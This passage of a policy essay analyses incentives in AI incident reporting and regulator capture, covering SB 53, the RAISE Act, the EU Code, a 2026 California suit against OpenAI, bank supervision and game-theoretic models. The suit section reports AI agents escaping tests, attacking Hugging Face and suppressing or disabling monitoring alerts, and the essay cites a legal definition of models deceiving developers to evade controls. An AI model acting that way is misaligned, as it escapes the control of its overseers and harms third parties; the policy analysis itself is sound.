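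The EPA has offered a discount of this kind since 1995. It waives the punitive part of the fine if a firm finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it, though the firm may still have to pay back what it gained. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations firms reported with those the EPA found itself. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. Firms may have kept quiet about the serious ones, or their checks may have been better at finding missing forms. Either way, a regulator shouldn't judge a discount by the number of reports it brings in.

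### Five remedies and how developers can game them

| Remedy | Intended effect | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Ignorance becomes a violation | Run a test that seldom finds anything |
| Reduced fine for reporting | Reporting costs less than getting caught | Report small faults, and confess to large ones only when exposure is close |
| Safe harbour for reported facts | Nobody can use the report against the developer | Include a deliberate violation in a long report to protect it |
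| Whistleblower protection | Hidden findings are more likely to come out | Tell fewer people and write less down |
| Penalty for late reports | Delay costs money | Put off deciding that an incident has happened |

In the first example, a duty to test works only if skipping the test costs the developer more than $18 million and hiding a finding costs it more than $100 million. Even then, the developer could choose a poor test that costs $100,000 and has a 1% chance of finding the hazard. Its average payoff would be 0.01 × (15 − 100) − 0.1 = −$0.95 million instead of −$18 million. The duty would therefore need the same checks on testers' effort as tests for dangerous capabilities do.

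Aviation has a safe harbour that limits this kind of gaming. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, but not for a crime, a deliberate violation or an accident. Pilots have reason to trust the system because NASA cannot punish them. A similar scheme for AI could protect an engineer who reports a near miss without protecting a company that planned a violation. Keeping reports anonymous would be harder, though, because there are only five to ten frontier developers, and an expert could often recognise one from the description of its model.

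Protecting whistleblowers raises the expected penalty for hiding a finding. As the earlier table showed, this alone can lead a developer to stop testing, so the protection should also cover employees who report that a manager cancelled or narrowed a test to avoid a bad result. Companies can also discourage reports through contracts. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from such promises.

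Penalties for late reporting can discourage developers that have missed the deadline from reporting at all. Suppose a developer that reports late is always fined $1 million, while one that never reports has a 20% chance of being caught and fined the same amount. Never reporting costs $200,000 on average, so a developer that has missed the deadline expects to lose less money by staying silent. The fine could instead start low and rise each week, but it should stay below what the developer would expect to lose by never reporting.

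### What the rules require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The state's new AI office | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
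| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who deal with the most serious risks | General state labour law | A promise not to retaliate, alongside the EU's whistleblower directive |

The European deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories also promise to update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to send a short report early and complete it later.

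California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

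The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore escape from a test and break into another company's computers without meeting any of the first three definitions. The fourth might apply, but the developer could argue that its model hadn't deceived it, or that the risk of a catastrophe hadn't materially risen.

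The EU's rules are likely to cover more cyberattacks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and that the Code uses similar wording. Neither document is binding, but the Commission's reading matters because it alone enforces these rules. Lawyers could still dispute how far the reporting duty extends when a developer is testing a model it hasn't released.

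California's special whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a person inside the company with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it and brief their officers and directors every quarter. An engineer who notices a problem but does not work on safety must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

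New York's legislators removed whistleblower clauses from the RAISE Act before they passed it in 2025. Employees there rely instead on section 740 of the state's labour law. That section also covers former employees and independent contractors, so in that respect it protects more people than California's special rules do.

### Managing what regulators can see

The New York Times reported in March 2017 that Uber had gone further than staying silent, using a software tool called Greyball to avoid officials in cities where its service lacked permission to operate. Uber showed people it suspected of working for the authorities a version of the app with imaginary cars or none, so officials investigating the service couldn't get a ride while ordinary customers nearby could. Uber first defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including competitors and people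 working with officials on "stings". Within days, it said it would stop using Greyball against local regulators.

Portland's transport bureau found that when Uber entered the city without permission in December 2014, the company tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and denied 29 ride requests from the bureau's enforcement officers. Tagging a few accounts was enough to hide the service because the city relied on a small number of staff using the ordinary app.

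An AI developer could similarly give a public tester's account a more cautious model. Regulators can make this harder by testing through accounts the developer can't link to them and comparing the answers with those ordinary customers get. They could also pay customers to share records of their use.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a regulator that can penalise harm only if it has evidence, much of which the developer controls. The developer chooses how open to be about its system and how much to spend on reducing harm. A business customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The customer gains little from monitoring if switching to another supplier would be expensive, because it can't credibly threaten to leave.

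In the equilibrium of Burnat and Davidson's model, the developer is exactly as open as buyers or certifiers require, because more openness would cost it money and make a penalty more likely. It still spends money on reducing harm, but only in proportion to the penalties it expects. They call it proxy compliance when the developer meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

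A duty to report incidents raises the developer's expected penalty by μρ times the probability of harm, where ρ is the share of incidents that reach the regulator in a usable form and μ is the scale of the penalty. The first three rows below come from the paper's worked example, in which the probability of harm is 0.6 if the developer does nothing. The other rows apply the paper's formula to the same example with μ set to 1, the scale of the ordinary penalty.

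| Setting | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audits | 0.37 |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audits | 0.27 |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audits | 0 |
| Switching is expensive, 5% of incidents reach the regulator | 0.33 |
| Switching is expensive, 20% reach it | 0.19 |
| Switching is expensive, 42% reach it | 0 |

Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the numbers are illustrative, so a legislature can't use the table to decide what share of incidents would be enough. The table does show why a duty that captures few incidents achieves little, even if every report the regulator receives is honest.

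The model also leaves out wilful ignorance, because it assumes that the developer already knows the risk and that a fixed share of incidents reaches the regulator. In practice, a developer that expects a large penalty for each reported incident could monitor less, and a smaller share would then reach the regulator. A regulator needs to set standards for monitoring as well as penalties for what the monitoring finds.

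### California's suit against OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is the first major test of what a developer tells the authorities. OpenAI acknowledged the attack in a report of 26 August, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invited anyone with information about such incidents to contact his office.

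A coalition of attorneys general from other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. It also asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the breach until the company could show they were safe.

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties that he may name later in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

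The cover page does not cite SB 53, and neither CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under it. A breach of another statute can show that a practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 could still come into the case that way. But the two older laws let the state argue about misleading promises and dangerous tests without proving that an escape met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

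The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It wants a court order to change the company's practices, any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalty would be $400,000. Courts can also count each misleading communication separately, which could make the penalty far larger, but an order to change its practices would probably still affect OpenAI more.

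According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office has been less careful, describing the attack on Hugging Face as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The total does not separate minor losses of control, such as an agent sending one unauthorised request, from serious ones, such as a group of agents breaking into another company.

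The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered the office's "detailed questions" about the incidents. A company can have legitimate reasons to redact documents, such as protecting a victim's security, and no court has decided whether OpenAI had such reasons.

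OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour. He said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. According to the Associated Press, he pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

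The complaint also describes incidents at other organisations, including one in June 2026 in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK. It says OpenAI claims it only learned it had lost control of its agents when Hugging Face told it about the July attack. If both statements are true, OpenAI could hardly have recognised the June access, or warned the Australian government, before July.

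A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that first delay. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to tell the owner of an affected system, though OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations. A regulator could require every report to give the dates of the access, the discovery and the notice to the victim. A long gap between access and discovery would be a sign of poor monitoring, and the developer should have to explain any long delay after discovery.

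The case had made little progress by late November. IBTimes UK noted after the filing that no court had ruled on the allegations. Bonta repeated the allegations in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

Other developers will probably notice that OpenAI supplied the most damaging number in the complaint. A developer that kept no count would have had no total to give the state. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own publications, including an October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press. But Bonta is suing over unsafe tests and allegedly misleading statements, and the state could hardly ignore an admission just because the company had made it voluntarily.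 He also alleges that OpenAI told the public about only a third of the incidents.

The state could make it safer for developers to be candid by requiring every large developer to log each loss of control under a common definition and report the total every quarter. The regulator would respond to a high total with questions, and reserve penalties for missing logs, false entries and faults that the developer left uncorrected. Developers would still be tempted to define incidents narrowly, so the regulator would need to check the log against a random sample of raw test records. It could then also check OpenAI's claim that its competitors have the same problem.

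## Keeping the regulator honest

An incident log helps only if someone at the regulator reads it and acts on it. Staff may avoid strict enforcement to protect their careers or budgets, defend past decisions, hide mistakes, please the industry, meet a performance target or stop companies from moving elsewhere. A remedy for one of these motives may not address the others.

### What the industry can offer

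In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Economists call this capture. A safety rule might cost each of five companies $50 million a year and be worth a dollar or two a year to each member of the public. The companies will hire lobbyists to fight it, while most voters will never hear of it.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1991 how a company can gain from a friendly agency even if nobody lies. In their model, a legislature pays a firm for a service without knowing the firm's costs, and an agency sometimes discovers them. A firm with low costs makes extra profit as long as the legislature thinks its costs may be high, so it will share some of that profit with the agency in return for silence. The agency can't forge evidence, but it can hide what it found, and the legislature can't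 distinguish this from finding nothing.

An AI regulator might similarly find that a model needs more safety work, which would cost the developer $50 million in delayed sales. The developer can't pay officials openly, so it offers favours such as a future job, and each dollar it spends is worth perhaps 20 cents to them. The officials could then gain up to $10 million by staying silent, and the legislature can hardly offer a bonus that large for speaking up. But it can reduce what the developer stands to lose, for example by allowing the release with a temporary filter that costs $5 million. Officials would then gain at most $1 million from silence, or $100,000 if limits on job offers also cut the value of a favour to 2 cents per dollar.

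*Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) finds that punishing bribers and punishing officials who return favours can have opposite effects. In its model, a briber decides whether to offer a bribe, an official keeps any bribe and decides whether to return the favour, and an inspector decides whether to investigate. The table applies the paper's formulas to invented payoffs. The briber pays 2 for a bribe and gains 10 if the official returns the favour. The official gains 1 by returning the favour, perhaps because bribers value reliable partners. If the inspector investigates, the initial penalties are 5 for offering a bribe and 5 for returning the favour. The inspector gains 10 from investigating a completed exchange and 2 from investigating an unreturned bribe, but loses 1 from investigating when there was no bribe.

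| Penalties | Cases investigated | Bribes offered | Bribes that officials return | Completed exchanges, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 5 | 20% | 19% | 30% | 5.6% |
| Official's raised to 20 | 5% | 21% | 23% | 4.7% |
| Briber's raised to 20 | 20% | 13% | 60% | 7.7% |

The official's penalty determines the inspection rate, because officials return favours whenever the expected penalty is less than the 1 they gain. If only the briber's penalty rises, the inspection rate stays the same and developers who bribe face a higher expected penalty. In the new equilibrium, officials return favours more often, because developers would otherwise stop offering bribes. Developers offer fewer bribes, but more exchanges are completed. Raising the official's penalty reduces completed exchanges, although it slightly increases the number of offers.

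Spengler concludes that the law should punish officials as heavily as possible for returning favours, and bribers as lightly as possible. The case for light penalties on bribers depends on the briber, the official and the inspector all adjusting fully to one another, which the students in Rauhut's theft experiment failed to do. It also assumes that the inspector can't be bribed. The advice to punish officials heavily is safer to follow, and it suggests that an ethics law for AI regulators should specifically penalise official decisions made in return for a favour.

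### Old mistakes and new targets

Officials can also be lenient when the industry offers them nothing in return. In 1993 the economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor described a bank regulator that wants the public to think it is good at its job. Closing a failing bank would suggest that the regulator had supervised it badly, so the regulator keeps the bank open too long and hopes it recovers.

An AI regulator that has approved a model could face the same temptation when it later finds a serious fault. For example, a recall might do 5 units of harm to the public and 10 to the regulator's reputation, while waiting carries a 30% chance of an incident that does 100 units of harm to the public and 25 to the regulator's reputation. Waiting does less harm to the regulator's reputation on average (7.5 units instead of 10), so the regulator prefers to wait, although this does more harm to the public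 (30 units instead of 5). A team that had no part in the original approval would have less reason to delay. Harsh criticism of every recall makes the problem worse, because it makes admitting a mistake more damaging to the regulator.

Governments often try to discipline public bodies with numerical targets, which the bodies can then game. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied this in the English health service in 2006. From 2001 the government gave hospitals and ambulance services star ratings, and managers with poor ratings could lose their jobs. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their recorded times to meet the limit. Services also varied widely in how many emergency calls they classed as life-threatening, from under 10% to over 50%. An eye hospital met its target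 for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Reported waiting times fell sharply across the health service, but Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

A government might require an AI regulator to close 95% of incident reports within 30 days. Staff could meet the target by spending their time on simple cases, or by closing difficult cases on day 29 and opening new ones for the same incidents. If the agency published how long each case took, outsiders could detect this from the unusual number of cases closed just before the deadline.

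### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banking provides the best evidence of how much a regulator's position affects its judgement. A bank with a state charter answers to its state's regulator and to a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s the state and federal regulators have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

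Banks can't choose who examines them next, and the schedule doesn't depend on their finances. A steady difference between federal and state ratings is therefore very likely to come from the regulators rather than the banks. Both regulators use the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in severe trouble. Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

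Banks held more capital and reported more bad loans when a federal regulator was in charge. Some began adjusting their figures in the two quarters before a federal visit, so the ratings may understate how much tougher the federal examiners were. The stricter supervision did not noticeably slow lending growth.

What happened to the banks afterwards suggests that the states were too lenient, rather than that the federal examiners were too strict. The gap between state and federal ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank was also more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than the state had. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood. These are correlations, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal number of troubled banks isn't zero.

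They examined three possible reasons for the states' leniency:

- **Concern for the local economy** had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, its examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones. They may have wanted to save jobs, but troubled banks need strict supervision most in a bad economy.
- **Lack of skill and money** also mattered. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, rated banks more like the federal regulators did.
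- **Corruption** found no support. States with more corruption convictions were not more lenient, and states whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter.

The finding on job moves is surprising, because an examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a reason to please it. Agarwal and colleagues think that banks hire the best examiners and that frequent moves therefore indicate a skilled agency. Individual examiners could still have done favours for a future employer without it showing in a state average. The evidence looked less clear in the 2012 version of the study, which listed capture among the possible explanations.

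Regulators may also be lenient to avoid losing the firms they oversee to another regulator. State agencies charge banks fees that rise with a bank's size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examining them. The states were especially lenient with large banks. Fear of losing fees could explain this, but so could the fact that large banks employ more people and are harder to understand. Some lenders have changed supervisors to escape scrutiny. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators questioned its property valuations and some of its riskier loans.

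### Why inspectors need some freedom

Inspectors may find fewer extreme polluters if a legislature replaces officials' judgement with a fixed schedule or a lottery to prevent its misuse. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2018 on a later experiment in Gujarat, in which the state's pollution board roughly doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

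The economists then used a model to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing them at random. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they visited half the plants less than once a year and the plants they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The visits they chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have, even though their information about pollution was poor.

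Inspectors in Gujarat used their discretion to find the worst offenders. State bank examiners, however, went easy on banks in a weak economy when they had discretion. An AI regulator needs discretion too, so that it can visit a developer the day after a whistleblower calls. But it should also choose some inspections at random, partly to check its own judgement. If random inspections find as many violations as the ones its staff choose, the staff are either choosing badly or avoiding the worst offenders.

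### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has already tried requiring AI audits with a weak agency enforcing them. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40% of male applicants and 20% of female ones, the ratio for women is 0.5. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants about the tool.

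The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the software's output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human. A manager can say that the score is only one of many considerations, and nobody outside the company can easily check. Employers therefore have "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). The paper reports that employers published only 19 audits in the first six months. In a separate study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law or may have decided that it doesn't apply.

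Even an employer that orders an audit has some leeway. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. They also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. But applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and those who most need a warning are applying to employers that publish nothing. The department received only two complaints in about two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the State Comptroller. When the comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, only three reached the right place. They also reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department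 had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". Both the department and the lenient state bank supervisors seem to have lacked skill and resources, and there is no sign that anyone bribed them. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Stronger enforcement may still have a limited effect, since fines start at $500 (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026) and an employer can avoid the law by giving the software slightly less weight.

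The state laws on frontier AI are harder to escape in this way because they depend on revenue and training compute, which others can check. But the authorities still have to look for companies that should have registered and didn't. They could compare the register with data centre contracts, large chip purchases and model releases instead of waiting for complaints.

### Industry influence on AI policy

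Kevin Wei, then affiliated with the RAND Corporation, and his co-authors interviewed 17 experts for a 2024 study of how AI companies influence American policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which questions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned ordinary lobbying, ten mentioned influence through company-funded academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The study is based on expert opinion, so it can't show how often these methods changed a law.

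Much of this influence has since become more open. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. It soon announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in his campaign for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. The final RAISE Act has much smaller fines than the version the legislature passed in 2025, which could be capture or a reasonable compromise to match California. It would be easier to tell if officials had to publish the drafts companies sent them and explain each change they accepted.

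Public testing institutes depend on the industry for access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ skilled testers, but unlike the EU's AI Office, they have no legal right to test models, and developers generally give them access voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, despite agreeing to do so the previous November. Cooperation improved later that year, when the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Like METR, these institutes risk losing access to the next model if they publish a harsh report, and without access they would struggle to justify their budgets.

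The American institute also has mixed duties. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name and said the institute would also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Defending the industry abroad may make it harder for the institute to criticise the same industry at home.

### States, Washington and Brussels

Governments also worry that strict rules will drive away investment. In the following example, two states each choose between strict and lenient rules. A lenient state attracts investment worth 6 from a strict one. Each lenient state also causes an expected harm of 4 to both states, because an AI disaster can cross borders.

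| | State B is strict | State B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| State A is strict | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| State A is lenient | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

Each state does better by being lenient whatever the other does, so both end up at −8 when they could have had 0. But this holds only if a company can escape a state's rules by moving away. If the rules apply to everyone who sells there, a lenient state attracts no investment and bears more harm, so both states prefer strict rules. The EU AI Act applies this principle by covering companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. Banks could switch supervisors more easily because their choice of charter determines who supervises them.

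Developers can still threaten to withhold their products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new multimodal model in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Developers can also ask a higher level of government to overrule a strict regulator. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A lenient state can't reverse the California Attorney General's actions the way a state bank examiner can reverse another examiner's, but a federal law or a court could.

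New York adopted much of California's approach, and Illinois went further by requiring audits, so the states haven't simply competed to be lenient. Because the three states use similar thresholds, a developer has less to gain from playing one against another, but a badly chosen threshold is wrong in all three.

The European Commission has to enforce its rules against companies whose home government objects to those rules. In the first year its rules for general-purpose models applied, it promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith. Its AI Office also has to promote European AI. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models in August 2026, and four months is too little time to judge the AI Office by its fines. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and took two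 years to fine it €120 million. The US government condemned the fine, and soon afterwards barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that Act, from entering the country. Officials who enforce the AI Act could reasonably expect similar treatment.

The AI Office can ask a company for documents, or evaluate a model, without announcing it. This protects business secrets and lets a cooperative company correct a problem quickly. But as with the silent agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, outsiders can't tell an office that works quietly from one that does very little. The AI Office could publish the number of requests, evaluations and corrections each quarter without naming the companies.

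### Regulators that enforce when users watch

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models what makes a regulator enforce safety rules. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group tend to copy others who are doing better. A regulator receives funding b when users adopt AI, for example from a tax on sales. Enforcement costs it c, and punishing an unsafe developer costs it a further v.

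If x is the share of users who adopt AI and y is the share of developers who are safe, a regulator's gain from enforcing is

−c − x(1 − y)v.

This is always negative, because the regulator gets its funding whether or not it enforces. Regulators therefore stop enforcing and developers stop complying, however large the fine. Users keep adopting AI only if unsafe AI is still better for them than no AI.

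A government can pay the regulator a reward g for each unsafe developer it catches. The gain then becomes −c + x(1 − y)(g − v), which is positive only while enough developers are unsafe. Enforcement therefore fades once developers comply and resumes when unsafe ones return, as it does with bounties for private regulators.

Alalawi and colleagues also let users adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding, so its gain from enforcing rises by bx. The table uses their values, b = 4 and v = 0.5, and assumes everyone is willing to adopt AI.

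| Conditions | Gain if all developers are unsafe | Gain if half are safe | Gain if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement costs 0.5, no reward | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Enforcement costs 0.5, reward of 2 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Enforcement costs 0.5, no reward, users respond to reputation | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Enforcement costs 5, no reward, users respond to reputation | −1.5 | −1.25 | −1 |

When enforcement is cheap, attentive users give the regulator a reason to keep enforcing the rules even after every developer has become safe, but they can't when enforcement costs more than the regulator's funding (5 versus 4 in the model). Testing frontier models is expensive, so Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own testing capacity and subsidise promising outside evaluators.

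In this version of the model, every user who adopts AI first checks the regulator's reputation. In practice, many people will use a popular product without knowing who regulates it. The incentive in the third row then depends on the share of users who do check, which would have to exceed about one in eight once all developers are safe. A few large business customers could make up that share, but they would care much less about a disaster that mainly hurts strangers than about faults that hurt them. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models trust as checking an AI system less often, also warns that incentives can let companies shift growing risks onto users.

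In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the user, the developer and the regulator. All three players in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. In single-round games, letting users respond to the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o players more trusting and compliant, but Mistral's users stopped trusting and its developers and regulators stopped cooperating. In ten-round games, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's fell and then recovered.

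Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and opinions about regulation in their training data, but they didn't test this. Results that change with the choice of model are poor evidence about human officials. They are more useful as a warning to agencies consulting a language model about when to enforce a rule, because another model might produce the opposite recommendation.

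### Safeguards

Publishing the date and result of each inspection helps show that an agency has kept its promised inspection rate. The agency should also publish how it chose each inspection and how long it took to act on the findings, to expose any leniency. It can withhold details that would reveal a security weakness. Individual dates and durations are more useful than averages, which can hide a rush to close cases just before a deadline. But publication can lead staff to do more short, easy inspections, so the data should include the hours spent on each.

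A separate body should therefore repeat some of the regulator's work, as the comptroller did in New York City. It would need its own experts and access to the confidential files. Because there are few frontier developers, a small sample can easily miss a bad decision. If a regulator clears 20 releases in a year, two of them wrongly, a random review of five has a 45% chance of including at least one of the wrong decisions. A review of ten has a 76% chance. The reviewer should also look at cases the regulator never opened, and should report to the legislature rather than to the minister who sets the regulator's targets.

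Limits on job moves can stop an official from deciding a case that involves a likely employer. The evidence from banking is a reason to keep these limits narrow, since an agency that bans all later work in the industry may end up with less skilled staff. The agency could require officials to report job talks with a company at once and hand over any case involving it. It could also make them wait a year after leaving before they join a developer they had supervised, and keep paying them during that year. A year's salary of $200,000 would be small compared with the value of a single favourable decision. The limits should also cover staff who come from developers, because they may be reluctant to criticise work they did there.

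A regulator with independent funding doesn't lose money when it displeases a company or a minister. As with the pooled fees for auditors, the legislature could charge all covered developers a levy, fixed for several years at a time. The budget shouldn't shrink when one developer leaves the state or grow when the agency imposes more fines. It should also be large enough for the agency to run its own tests, since otherwise the agency has to rely on what developers tell it. A secure budget can also protect a lazy agency, so the legislature should make part of the next budget depend on the outside review.
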